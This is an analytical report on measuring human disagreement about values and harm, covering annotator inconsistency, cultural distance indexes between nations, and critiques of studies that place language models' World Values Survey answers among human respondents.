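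Even these pairs may not be fully equivalent. Two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems had average scores of 80 and 65. Random errors would cancel out across about 90 people, so the wording must have made a systematic difference. Perhaps "ignoring alarms" sounds more reckless than suppressing an automatic shutdown, or perhaps people understood one of the technical descriptions better. On a pair of harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5 percent of people gave the two questions scores more than 30 points apart.

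Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency isn't random. They compared how much each person's harm scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much randomly chosen scores by the same person varied. People whose scores varied less within themes rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. But the prompts within a theme range from mild to severe, so someone who carefully distinguishes between them will also have a high variance, and this measure can't be used to separate careful raters from careless ones.

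The paper's most quoted effect is also smaller than reported. According to the paper, removing the less consistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. In the detailed results, which come from simulated panels of five, removing the less consistent half changed 17 of 150 verdicts, or 11 percent. Removing the more consistent half changed 11 verdicts. Together these are 28 verdicts, or 18.7 percent, so the reported figure seems to add the two experiments.

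### Differences that random slips cannot explain

Random mistakes cancel out in large groups, so if the averages of two groups differ by more than sampling error can explain, the groups must differ in something else, such as their values or how they understood the question.

In PluriHarms, frequent social media users and people with more experience of toxic behaviour online rated prompts as more harmful. Participants who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ratings. These differences are statistically significant but small. Personal traits explained 2.3 percent of the variance in ratings, or 6.9 percent when Li and colleagues allowed traits to interact (for example, when education changes the effect of empathy). Features of the prompts explained 27.3 percent. Most of the variance remains unexplained, and it includes both rating mistakes and individual views that demographic categories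 don't capture.

Some of that remainder must reflect stable differences between raters, because safety models adapted to individual raters predicted the ratings significantly better than unadapted models. Adapting to each rater would not have helped if people differed only through random slips. Part of the improvement may come from differences in how raters use the scale, though, since one person's 70 can mean the same as another's 90.

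PRISM shows that people also differ in what they want from AI in general. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. They broadly agreed on qualities such as factual accuracy and fluency, which had average ratings of 86 to 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed more about how important it was for a model to reflect their own values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Kirk and colleagues recruited samples matched to the census in the United States and Britain, but all participants spoke English, and the whole group leans white, Western and educated. Because participants wrote their own prompts, PRISM can't show how often two people would disagree about the same answers.

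Other datasets collect several judgements of the same material. DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) has done this since 2023 for the safety of chatbot conversations. For general preferences, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, which is enough to begin to distinguish disagreement spread evenly across prompts from disagreement concentrated on certain ones.

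Before building the dataset, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. One was the default answer of Llama 3.3, a Meta model. The researchers selected the other three to represent the two ends and the middle of a value dimension. Most prompts used one of two dimensions that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional to secular values, and the second from emphasizing survival and security to emphasizing self-expression.

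People's scores spread across both dimensions in every country, while almost all of the 21 language models, answering in English, scored on the side of secular values and self-expression. Only 41 percent of people scored within the models' range. The variety on these everyday prompts was within each country, and the two dimensions explained little of the difference between countries.

The analysis probably exaggerates the contrast, because the main results leave out every case in which a person preferred the default Llama answer. People preferred it 61 percent of the time in the United States and 35 percent in India. The default answers generally leaned towards secular values or self-expression, so this removes many of the cases in which people liked a typical model answer. When the researchers put these cases back, people's scores shifted towards self-expression but stayed balanced between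 traditional and secular values.

People's scores also rest on far fewer choices than the models' scores. An American saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if the two were equally common. Excluding the default answers leaves about three choices per dimension. The researchers scored the three selected answers 0, 0.5 and 1. If someone picked among them at random, the average of three picks would have a standard deviation of 0.24. A model's score averages about 21 prompts per dimension, so random picking would give a standard deviation of only 0.09. People would therefore look more varied than models even if both chose at random.

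The variety may still be real, but the survey can't show how much of it is stable. Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset is better suited to this because the median annotator made 67 comparisons. One could split each person's choices into two halves and score each half separately. If the choices were random, a person's score on one half would not predict their score on the other.

### Correcting for random slips

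When a repeat rate is available, we can use it to estimate how much people would disagree if nobody made mistakes. Suppose people give the same label 85 percent of the time when they see a pair again, and two people agree 73 percent of the time. The 85 percent figure is only an illustration, since none of the studies above measured self-consistency for choices between two answers.

Let each person have a settled answer to every pair and give it with probability c. The two labels match if the person gives the settled answer both times or slips both times:

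c² + (1 − c)² = 0.85

This makes c about 0.918, so people slip on about 8 percent of pairs.

Now take two people, and let T be the share of pairs on which their settled answers are the same. On those pairs, their labels match 85 percent of the time, for the same reason that one person's two labels do. When their settled answers differ, the labels match only if exactly one of them slips, which happens 15 percent of the time. The observed agreement is therefore

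0.85T + 0.15(1 − T) = 0.73

and T = 0.58/0.70, or about 83 percent. People truly disagree on 17 percent of pairs, not 27 percent. More than a third of the apparent disagreement was noise.

The result is sensitive to the repeat rate. The following figures all assume that two people agree 73 percent of the time.

| People repeat their own label | Slips per label | True agreement | True disagreement |
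|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 73% | 27% |
| 95% | 3% | 76% | 24% |
| 90% | 5% | 79% | 21% |
| 85% | 8% | 83% | 17% |
| 80% | 11% | 88% | 12% |
| 75% | 15% | 96% | 4% |
| 73% | 16% | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, people agree with each other as often as with themselves, and slips explain all of the disagreement.

The correction can change how an AI compares with people. Suppose a model also agrees with people 73 percent of the time, so that its ratio is 1, but never slips. Its label then matches a person's 91.8 percent of the time when the person's settled answer is the same as the model's, and 8.2 percent of the time when it differs. For the labels to match 73 percent of the time overall, the model must truly agree with people on 77.5 percent of pairs. It disagrees with them on 22.5 percent, while they disagree with each other on 17.1 percent, so the corrected ratio is 1.31. A model that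 slips as often as people do would keep its ratio of 1, so researchers need to measure the consistency of both the model and people.

The calculation assumes two possible answers, no ties, and that everyone is equally likely to slip on every pair. It also assumes that slips are independent, both between people and between one person's two attempts. Someone who remembers the first label and repeats it will look too consistent, and the correction will be too small. If a confusing layout makes many people slip on the same pairs, they will agree in their errors, and the correction will be too large.

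Slips are also unlikely to be equally common on all pairs. Suppose instead that everyone has a firm preference on 70 percent of pairs and picks at random on the other 30 percent, as some of Converse's respondents seemed to do. People would again repeat their labels 85 percent of the time (0.70 + 0.15). To agree with each other 73 percent of the time, they would have to agree on 83 percent of the pairs where they have a preference. They would then really disagree on only 12 percent of all pairs, and on 30 percent they would have no preference for an AI to match.

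The correction also doesn't isolate differences in values. Someone who always skims long answers, or who takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring", will give the same label twice, so that label will be treated as the person's settled answer. Disagreements that come from tastes in length and format also remain. If refusals played a part in a quarter of the true disagreements, as they seem to in the diverging pairs that Zhang, Wang and colleagues sampled from MultiPref, then values were likely to be at stake in only about 4 percent of all pairs, out of the 17 percent with true disagreements.

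Collecting the missing repeat rates would be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5 to 8 percent of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. In a project with 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, 500 repeats would add $250 to the $5,000 cost. If annotators gave the same label both times on 85 percent of the repeated items, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way. An observed agreement rate of 73 percent would then imply agreement of about 80 to 86 percent after correcting for inconsistent labeling.

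## How far apart nations are, and how far apart people within a nation are

A human baseline for an AI's values can use the distances between individuals or the distances between nations. People who complain that a chatbot has "Western values" are thinking of nations. On most questions about values, nations are much closer to each other than their citizens are, so an AI's distance from humans can be ordinary compared with the distances between individuals but unusually large compared with those between nations.

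### The cultural fixation index

Psychologists have mostly studied people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) nations, especially the United States. *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* (Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues, 2020) measures how far other populations are from these, using an index adapted from population genetics. The original fixation index measures how far two populations have separated genetically. Biologists pick a place in the genome where people carry different variants, such as those for blue or brown eyes, and calculate how much of the variation lies between the populations rather than within them. The cultural fixation index treats survey questions as places in the genome and answers as variants.

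For one question, the index is

(H_T − H_g) / H_T

H_T is the chance that two people picked at random from both nations combined give different answers. H_g is the chance that two people picked at random from the same nation give different answers, averaged over the two nations.

Suppose a third of one nation and two thirds of another say yes, and both nations count equally. Half of the combined population says yes, so H_T is 2 × ½ × ½, or 0.5. Within either nation, H_g is 2 × ⅓ × ⅔, or 0.444. The index is (0.5 − 0.444)/0.5, or 0.11. The index would be 0 if the same share of both nations said yes, and 1 if everyone in one nation said yes and everyone in the other said no.

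(The general formula printed in the paper divides by the number of nations minus one. With two nations, that would double these values and let the index reach 2, so it doesn't fit the paper's own worked examples. If the published distances came from the printed formula, nations are even closer together than the figures below suggest.)

The ratio used earlier in this report equals (1 + F)/(1 − F), where F is the index. Half of all random pairs from the combined population are compatriots, so H_T is the average of the rate at which compatriots differ and the rate at which people from different nations differ. In the example, compatriots differ 44.4 percent of the time, so people from different nations differ 55.6 percent of the time, or 1.25 times as often.

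Doubling the gap between two nations more than doubles the index. When their shares of yes answers are equally far above and below 50 percent, the index is the square of the gap, so a gap of 20 points gives 0.04 and a gap of 40 points gives 0.16.

Muthukrishna and colleagues used two waves of the World Values Survey from 2005 to 2014, which covered 170,247 people in 80 countries. They averaged the index over questions about values, beliefs and behaviour that people could plausibly learn from their culture. They merged "very important" with "rather important", and "strongly agree" with "agree", because some societies favour extreme answers. Merging the answers removes some false differences but also hides real differences in how strongly people feel.

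Older measures mostly compared national averages. On a well-known scale of individualism, for instance, Brazil scores 38 and Turkey 37, although Brazilians vary more in their beliefs and values than Turks. The cultural fixation index compares how often people give each answer, so it can detect differences between nations with similar averages.

### Distances between countries and between regions

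The table shows some published distances. The last column is approximate because it applies the ratio formula as if every question had the same index.

| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China | How often an American and a person from this country differ, relative to compatriots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 | 1.05 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 | 1.10 |
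| Germany | 0.080 | 0.114 | 1.17 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 | 1.21 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 | 1.26 |
| Nigeria | 0.130 | 0.222 | 1.30 |
| China | 0.150 | – | 1.35 |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 | 1.44 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 | 1.61 |

The median country is 0.11 from the United States, the same distance as in the worked example. Egypt is the farthest, and every country is less than 0.3 from both the United States and China. An American and a Chinese person differ only about a third more often than two people from the same country do.

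Two countries at about the same distance from the United States can still be far from each other. Sweden and Colombia are 0.115 and 0.102 from the United States but 0.261 from each other, which is more than the distance between the United States and Egypt. So a single number for how "American" a population is leaves out most of what distinguishes it.

Muthukrishna and colleagues also compared regions within four large populations. The average distance between regions was 0.11 in India, 0.09 in the European Union, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. Two Indian regions are typically farther apart than India as a whole is from the United States. This is possible because a varied population gives a broad mix of answers, which brings it closer to other populations. The true American figure may be even smaller, because some regional samples may have had as few as 100 people, and two random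 samples of that size from the same population would differ by about 0.005 through chance alone.

The distances don't depend much on which questions are included. When the researchers randomly dropped half of the questions, the new distances from the United States correlated at 0.95 with the original ones, and those from China at 0.87. The distances depend more on the topic. An online tool described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Cultural and Psychological Distance* lets users calculate them separately for subjects such as politics, law and sexuality.

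Even small cultural distances can accompany real differences in behaviour. People in countries culturally farther from the United States were less likely to return a lost wallet (correlation −0.53 for wallets without money and −0.49 for wallets with money). United Nations diplomats from more distant countries left more parking tickets unpaid (correlation 0.40) in New York, where immunity protected them from penalties. Distance from China predicted few of these differences. This may be because the United States is psychologically unusual, or because researchers have mainly studied what looks unusual to Westerners.

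### How much of the variation lies between countries

The cultural fixation index compares nations two at a time. To compare many at once, researchers usually divide the variance in people's answers into two parts. Within-country variance is the spread of individuals around their own country's average, and between-country variance is the spread of the country averages. The country share is the between-country variance as a percentage of the total.

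In 2010, the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel argued that "cross-national differences dwarf the differences within given societies". They placed countries on a map with two value dimensions and noted that the typical spread among people within a country covered only a tiny part of the map.

Psychologists who study basic values have found the opposite. Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten such values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three datasets that measure values in different ways:

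| Survey | People | Countries | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | Students and teachers | 67 | 41,968 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | Representative samples | 19, all European | 42,359 |
| World Values Survey | Representative samples | 62 | 84,887 |

*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, which is evidence against the strong claim that culture determines values. Country explained only 2 to 12 percent of the differences between individuals' values on average, so at least 88 percent of the variance was within countries.

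If a culture is a set of shared meanings, people within a country should largely agree on values, while countries should differ. Fischer and Schwartz found that only conformity values looked like good candidates for measuring culture in this sense. Values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence were important almost everywhere, so they do little to distinguish one nation from another.

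An earlier study, Schwartz and Bardi's *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (2001), found similar agreement on the order of the values. It compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, schoolteachers from 56 and students from 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism were consistently the most important values, and power, tradition and stimulation the least important. In 83 percent of the samples, the average ranking correlated at 0.80 or higher with the worldwide one. These are averages, so many individuals could still put power or tradition first.

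In Europe, people with quite different priorities live in every country. *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* (Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, 2013) used data from 61,299 people in 33 countries. Respondents read 21 short descriptions of people and rated how similar each person was to themselves. The researchers subtracted each respondent's average rating, so that people who rated everything highly would not seem to value everything more than others do. They then sorted respondents into six types by their pattern of priorities. The largest type, with 38 percent of Europeans, had the weakest preferences among values. All six types appeared in all 33 countries, in different proportions.

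Magun and colleagues also object directly to Inglehart and Welzel's claim. Earlier work by two of them had found that the averages of European countries on Schwartz's dimensions lie well within two standard deviations of each other, so the populations overlap heavily. Other defenders of national culture had pointed out that regions tend to resemble other regions of the same country, but they compared regional averages, in which most of the variation between individuals cancels out.

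### Topics on which nations differ more

The country share depends heavily on the topic, which may explain part of the dispute. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, calculated it for 243 questions in wave 7 of the World Values Survey, using answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries. The table gives their average shares for six topics. The last column, calculated from these shares, compares the standard deviation of the national averages with the standard deviation of individuals within a nation.

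| Topic | Country share | Spread of national averages relative to spread within nations |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 0.67 |
| Religion | 26% | 0.59 |
| Corruption | 17% | 0.45 |
| Migration | 17% | 0.45 |
| Economy | 13% | 0.39 |
| Science and technology | 9% | 0.31 |

Even on sexuality, people within a country differ more than national averages do, and differences between countries never accounted for more than 50 percent of the variation in the study. The importance of family hardly varied between countries. In Fischer and Schwartz's data, nations also differed more than usual on being devout, for which Palikot and colleagues attribute about 25 percent of the variation to country.

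Inglehart and Welzel's map uses questions about religion, authority and sexuality, among others, so it emphasises the topics on which nations differ most. Combining several questions into one score also cancels some of the inconsistency in individual answers, which makes people within each nation look more alike. This doesn't make the map wrong, but a human baseline taken from it would not suit an AI's views on economics or science.

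The share also depends on which countries are in the survey. When Palikot and colleagues added data from the European Values Study, which brought in many more Western countries and reduced the questions to 139, the results correlated at only 0.60 with the original ones. Grouping people by town, region or broad cultural zone instead of country made much less difference.

Country shares and fixation indexes are not directly comparable, because the index measures each of two nations from the midpoint between them, which makes the difference look smaller. A country share of 10 percent corresponds to an index of about 0.05 between two typical nations, and a share of 20 percent to about 0.11. The median distance from the United States is therefore compatible with a country share near 20 percent. This share is higher than the figures for basic values, presumably because the World Values Survey also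 asks about topics such as religion and sexuality.

Abstract questions may hide some of the differences between nations. Hanel and colleagues point out that Turkish people value equality as much as people in other European countries do, but support gender equality less. A survey that asks only whether equality matters could therefore find agreement among people who would vote for different laws. In their own research, Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people at universities in Brazil, India and Britain to describe situations in which particular values mattered. The typical situations differed between countries, but people within each country also gave very different examples. Most participants could recognise which value an example from another country illustrated.

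Inconsistent answers have the opposite effect. They lower the measured country share because they add to the variance within a country but almost disappear from the average of a thousand people. If half of the within-country variance were noise, a measured country share of 10 percent would correspond to a true share of about 18 percent, and the 31 percent for sexuality to about 47 percent. Individuals would still vary more than nations, though only barely on sexuality.

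### What national averages can still reveal

Although country explains so little of what an individual values, Schwartz argued in 2014 that it still makes sense to speak of a national culture, because a national average can reveal a culture that individuals share only weakly. In his view, a culture influences people from outside, for example through schools and laws, and people respond differently depending on their temperament and experience. These differences mostly cancel out in the average.

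A numerical example shows how both claims can be true. Suppose national averages on some value have a standard deviation of 1 point, and individuals have a standard deviation of 3 points around their own nation's average. The variances are 1 and 9, so differences between nations account for 10 percent of the total variance. If a survey asks 1,000 people in each nation, the standard error of a national average is 3/√1000, or about 0.09 points, which is small enough to rank most nations reliably. But knowing a person's nationality reduces the typical error in guessing that person's position only from 3.16 to 3 points.

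An average may still describe a culture poorly. Two European countries with the same average could have different mixtures of the six types that Magun and colleagues found. They therefore prefer to describe a country by the share of its people who belong to each type.

People seem to overestimate how much groups differ. Hanel and colleagues cite a Canadian survey in which three quarters of Ontarians felt that Muslim immigrants had fundamentally different values from their own. In his thesis, *Human values and value instantiations* (2016), Hanel compared groups defined by gender, age, education, income, nation or religion, using data on 22 variables from 86,272 people. On average, two groups were more than 90 percent similar. He also found that readers judged group differences more accurately when a research report also presented the similarities.

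### A short scale and a long one

In the numerical example, the typical distances between people and between nations are:

| What we compare | Typical distance |
|---|---|
| Two national averages | 1.4 |
| A person and the average of their own nation | 3.0 |
| Two people from the same nation | 4.2 |
| Two people from different nations | 4.5 |

A scale based on the distance between national averages is only a third as long as one based on the distance between two people from the same nation. Two people from different nations are only slightly further apart than two compatriots.

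An AI that always gives an answer 3 points from the American average is as far from that average as a typical American is, so its ratio is 1. But it is more than twice as far from the American average as another nation's average typically is, so its values would look extremely foreign compared with those of other nations.

An AI 1.4 points from the American average would be as far from it as a typical foreign country is. The AI's distance from a random American would be 0.78 times the distance between two random Americans. If individual positions follow a bell curve, about 64 percent of Americans are farther from the American average than this AI would be.

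The appropriate scale depends partly on how people use the AI. One citizen's unusual views are offset by those of other citizens who are unusual in the opposite direction. If millions of people consult the same AI, its departures from the average aren't offset in this way. A consistent shift of 1.4 points in the advice a whole country receives could matter, even though a person with the same views would go unnoticed.

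### Comparing one agent with a nation

The cultural fixation index can make any single agent look foreign, because it treats the agent as a population whose members all agree. Suppose a nation splits evenly on a question and an agent always says yes. If the agent and the nation have equal weight, 75 percent of the combined answers are yes. H_T is then 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.375. H_g is the average of 0 for the agent, which never disagrees with itself, and 0.5 for the nation, or 0.25. The index is

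(0.375 − 0.25) / 0.375 = 0.33

This is larger than any of the published distances from the United States or China. But if the nation were the United States, every American would get the same score, whether they answered yes or no, so the score would not show that the agent is more foreign to Americans than Egyptians are. The agent differs from a random American half of the time, as often as two random Americans differ from each other, so its ratio is 1.

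On less evenly divided questions, the score depends on whether the agent sides with the majority:

| Share of the nation that says yes | Index for an agent that says yes | Index for an agent that says no | Average index for the nation's own citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.13 |

The most misleading case is in the 70 percent row. An agent that always gives the majority answer has the best possible ratio, 0.71, but its index is 0.18, about the same as the distance between the United States and Vietnam.

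Letting the AI's answers vary doesn't solve the problem. If researchers ask an AI the same question many times and it picks yes or no at random, its answers match those of an evenly divided nation and the index is 0, even though the AI has no view on the question and every citizen may have a firm one.

The index can still show which of several nations a single agent is closest to. On a yes-or-no question, its value falls as the share of people who agree with the agent rises, so it ranks the nations correctly. But it is a mistake to compare an agent's distance from a nation with the distances between nations. To find out whether an AI is unusual for an American, researchers should calculate the index for individual Americans, treating each as a population of one, and see where the AI falls among them. The same precaution applies when they compare a language model's survey answers with those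 of whole countries.

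## Where language models fall among survey respondents

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, asked which people language models resemble, because reports often compare the models with "human" performance as though people everywhere were alike. They put questions from wave 7 of the World Values Survey to one of OpenAI's GPT models and sampled 1,000 answers to each, to match the approximate size of a national sample. After cleaning the data, they compared the model's answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations on 262 variables.

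GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest. The researchers also ran a principal component analysis, which condenses many questions into a few dimensions and orders them by how much of the variation they capture. The results were much the same on the first two components, which captured 34 percent of the variation. On the third and fourth, GPT was an outlier among the countries.

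Atari and colleagues then correlated GPT's answers with each nation's average answers. The correlation was lower for nations culturally farther from the United States (r = −0.70 across 49 nations, using the cultural fixation index). It was higher for richer and more developed nations (r = 0.85 for both) and for nations where more people use the internet (r = 0.69). They think this is most likely because people in WEIRD nations wrote most of the training text. The correlations fit this explanation, but they would look similar if the pattern came from the people who later rated the model's answers.

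The resemblance extended beyond opinions to a task in which people see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and say which two belong together. People in WEIRD nations more often pair hair with beard, because both belong to one category, while people elsewhere more often pair it with shampoo. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

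The survey comparisons all use national averages, so a single American added to the analysis as a 66th nation would probably have been an outlier too.

### Ten value scores for people and models

*Do LLMs Have Values?* extends the comparison to 106 models and describes each by its scores on the ten Schwartz values. Its human data also come from wave 7 of the WVS. The models answered 242 of the survey's questions, mostly in English.

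Each model answered every question in 625 imagined situations, or about 150,000 queries per model. The situations combine four kinds of pressure (economic hardship, social norms, risk to the community and rank in a hierarchy) at five levels each. The survey's respondents answered each question once, with no imagined situation.

The researchers converted every answer to a number from 0 to 1. For example, "very important" became 1, "rather important" 0.66, "not very important" 0.33 and "not at all important" 0. They assigned each question to one or more of the ten values, then scored each person on a value by averaging that person's answers to its questions. Each person is a point in a ten-dimensional space, and each model is a set of points, one for each situation.

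Dividing a distance in this space by the square root of ten gives the typical gap on a single value. A distance of 0.5, for example, means that two sets of scores typically differ by about 0.16 on each value, or 16 percent of the scale.

### The distance between two clouds

To compare a model's cloud with a nation's, the researchers used the 2-Wasserstein distance. It measures how far one would have to move the points of one distribution, in the most economical way, to turn it into the other. If both distributions have a bell shape, the square of the distance is

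W₂² = |μₘ − μₕ|² + Tr(Σₘ + Σₕ − 2(Σₘ^½ Σₕ Σₘ^½)^½)

m stands for the model and h for the humans. μ is the average position of a cloud, and Σ is its covariance matrix, which describes how much the scores on each value vary and how they vary together. Tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The first term is the squared distance between the two averages, and the second measures the difference in spread, which is zero if the clouds have the same size and shape.

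With only one value, the formula becomes

W₂² = (μₘ − μₕ)² + (σₘ − σₕ)²

where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose a nation has an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and a model has an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The squared distance is 0.20² + 0.15² = 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.0625, so the distance is 0.25. The gap between the averages contributes 64 percent of the squared distance.

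### Farther away than any nation

The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484. Most of the models were farther than that from every country, including the United States.

About 91.9 percent of the squared distance came from the gap between averages. If each model's answers varied as much as a nation's, the distances would shrink by only about 4 percent (the square root of 0.919 is 0.959). The models' answers also varied less, and 11 of the 21 models the researchers chose as representative had a smaller total variance than any national group.

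The paper calls this pattern "value crystallization" and illustrates it with maps on which the models form tight islands at the edge of the human population. These maps exaggerate the separation because the method used to make them, UMAP, reduces ten dimensions to two by keeping similar points together and doesn't preserve distances. A model's 625 points are so similar that they tend to form an island wherever they lie in the original ten dimensions.

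The researchers also argue that larger and more refined models crystallize more completely, but their own figures suggest the opposite. The models they class as closed-source have an average spread on the map of 0.159, compared with 0.110 for the open ones, which are mostly much smaller. The two models with the widest spread in the table, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are also among the closest to the human average.

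### How far out people are

The paper's main table also lets us compare models with groups of people, because it gives the distance from the global human average for each model and for five groups. The researchers formed these groups, called archetypes, by clustering respondents with similar scores.

| Archetype | Share of respondents | Distance of its centre from the global average |
|---|---|---|
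| 1 | 37.1% | 0.171 |
| 2 | 14.4% | 0.316 |
| 3 | 24.4% | 0.499 |
| 4 | 13.7% | 0.322 |
| 5 | 10.5% | 0.691 |

The members of an archetype are on average at least as far from the global average as its centre is. The members of Archetype 5, about a tenth of all respondents, therefore have an average distance of 0.691 or more. Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.608, is farther from the human average than a nation is likely to be, but closer to it than many ordinary people are.

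Other models are much farther out, with GPT-5 at 0.974 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.505. Gemini's distance would mean that its scores typically differ from the human average by almost half of the scale on every value. Of the 22 models in the table (21 according to the text), six are no farther out than the centre of Archetype 5, and half are beyond 0.9.

The table also gives a human reference distance of 0.527, and the paper reports each model's distance as a percentage above or below it. GPT-5's distance, for example, is 84.9 percent above. The caption describes 0.527 as the average distance between one human and another. If that were right, the percentages would compare two different kinds of distance, because a model's distance is measured to the global average, not to another person. Neither the main text nor the supplement gives a formula for the reference distance.

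The archetypes show that the caption is probably wrong. Suppose every person sat exactly at the centre of their archetype. The average squared distance from the global average would then be

0.371 × 0.171² + 0.144 × 0.316² + 0.244 × 0.499² + 0.137 × 0.322² + 0.105 × 0.691² = 0.150

The square root is about 0.39. Two random people are typically √2 times as far from each other as one person is from the average, so they would be about 0.55 apart if everyone matched their archetype exactly. People also differ within archetypes, so the true distance must be larger. The figure of 0.527 is therefore almost certainly too small to be the distance between two people, but it does fit the typical distance between a person and the global average.

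The difference affects the ratio of AI-to-person distance to person-to-person distance. The table below gives this ratio under both readings, treating each model as a single agent at its average position.

| | Distance from the global average | Ratio if 0.527 is person to average | Ratio if 0.527 is person to person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.536 | 1.01 | 1.24 |
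| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 | 1.08 | 1.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.643 | 1.12 | 1.41 |
| Centre of Archetype 5 | 0.691 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | 1.49 | 1.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 | 2.14 | 2.94 |

Under the reading given in the caption, none of the 22 models would be within the human range. Under the more likely reading, two small models from the Chinese company Tencent are within it, Doubao 1.5 is on the boundary, and the two Claude models are slightly outside. GPT-5 and Gemini are well outside under both readings.

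A percentile would be more informative. The paper doesn't report one, but anyone could calculate it from the survey data and the models' scores. GPT-5 is nearly twice as far from the average as a typical person, so probably few people are farther from it.

The results don't show a steady trend that could be extended to later models. GPT-3.5 Turbo is at 1.079, GPT-4o at 0.952, GPT-4.1 at 1.027 and GPT-5 at 0.974. The supplement maps models up to GPT-5.2 but doesn't give their distances on this scale. All of these models now have successors, which might be closer to people or farther away.

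### One person under the same test

Almost anyone would fail the test that the models failed, because a single person has no spread. For someone at distance d from the average of their own nation, the formula reduces to

W₂² = d² + s²

where s² is the total variance of the nation.

In earlier surveys, between a tenth and a fifth of the variance lay between countries. If the same is true here, and 0.527 is the typical distance between a person and the global average, then s is between 0.47 and 0.50 within a typical country. A perfectly average citizen (d = 0) would then be about as far from their own nation as the two most dissimilar nations are from each other. A typical citizen (d = s) would be 0.67 to 0.71 from their own nation.

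About half of the typical citizen's squared distance comes from having no spread, compared with only 8 percent of a model's. The models still differ from people in the position of their averages, which range from closer than a typical person's to almost three times as far. But exceeding 0.484 doesn't by itself distinguish a model from a human being.

### Why treat a model as a population?

The researchers compare clouds rather than points for two main reasons. A model's answers change with the wording and the situation, so a single average discards information. They also argue that a model, trained on the writing of a great many people, resembles a population more than an individual.

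These are good reasons if someone wants to use a model in place of survey respondents. The researchers conclude that current models are poor substitutes, and the low variance supports that conclusion.

The reasons are weaker if the question is whether an AI's own values are unusual. A nation's spread comes from different people answering in the same circumstances, while a model's comes from one system answering in different circumstances. The closest human equivalent would be one person answering the survey in all 625 situations, and that person's answers would presumably also vary less than a nation's.

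The scoring method further reduces the models' spread. In each situation, the researchers averaged a model's possible answers, weighted by how likely the model was to give them. A model equally likely to say "very important" and "rather important" scored 0.83 every time, whereas a person equally torn between them would have scored either 1 or 0.66. Random variation therefore adds to the spread among people but hardly affects the spread among models, which may help explain why 11 models varied less than people in any nation.

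On the scale of individuals, this asymmetry makes the models look closer to people, because random slips in people's answers increase a typical person's measured distance from the average. If half of the variance in people's scores were noise, that person's real distance would be 0.37 instead of 0.53. Even Hunyuan 7B, the closest model in the table, would then be slightly outside the human range.

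Scores that average dozens of questions are probably less noisy, but at least one score, the one for power, seems to rest on far fewer. Later experiments tried to change the values of two small models, and every reported shift in power is a size that the average of two four-point questions could produce, such as 0.165, 0.33 or 0.5.

### What the ten scores measure

The distances also depend on whether the scores measure the values they are named after. Five language models, four of which were also among the models tested, assigned the survey questions to values by majority vote. All five assigned the question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, so a model that called friends very important would score higher on stimulation. In Schwartz's theory, however, stimulation is about excitement and novelty, and caring for people close to oneself is part of benevolence.

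Another reason for caution is that power has the second-highest score for humanity as a whole in the paper's table. Schwartz and Bardi, who used questions designed to measure these values, found that power ranked among the least important almost everywhere. The paper's finding that many models resemble people who prize stimulation, power and self-direction may therefore be weak evidence of what the models value.

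The printed formulas are also a problem, because they define a person's score as an average of numbers between 0 and 1 but a model's score as a sum in which some questions count negatively. The published distances are too small for unscaled sums, so the researchers must have adjusted them somehow. If they handled questions with a negative sign differently for people and for models, every model would shift in the same direction, and the shift would look like a gap in values. This is worth checking in the published code, since 91.9 percent of the distance comes from the averages.

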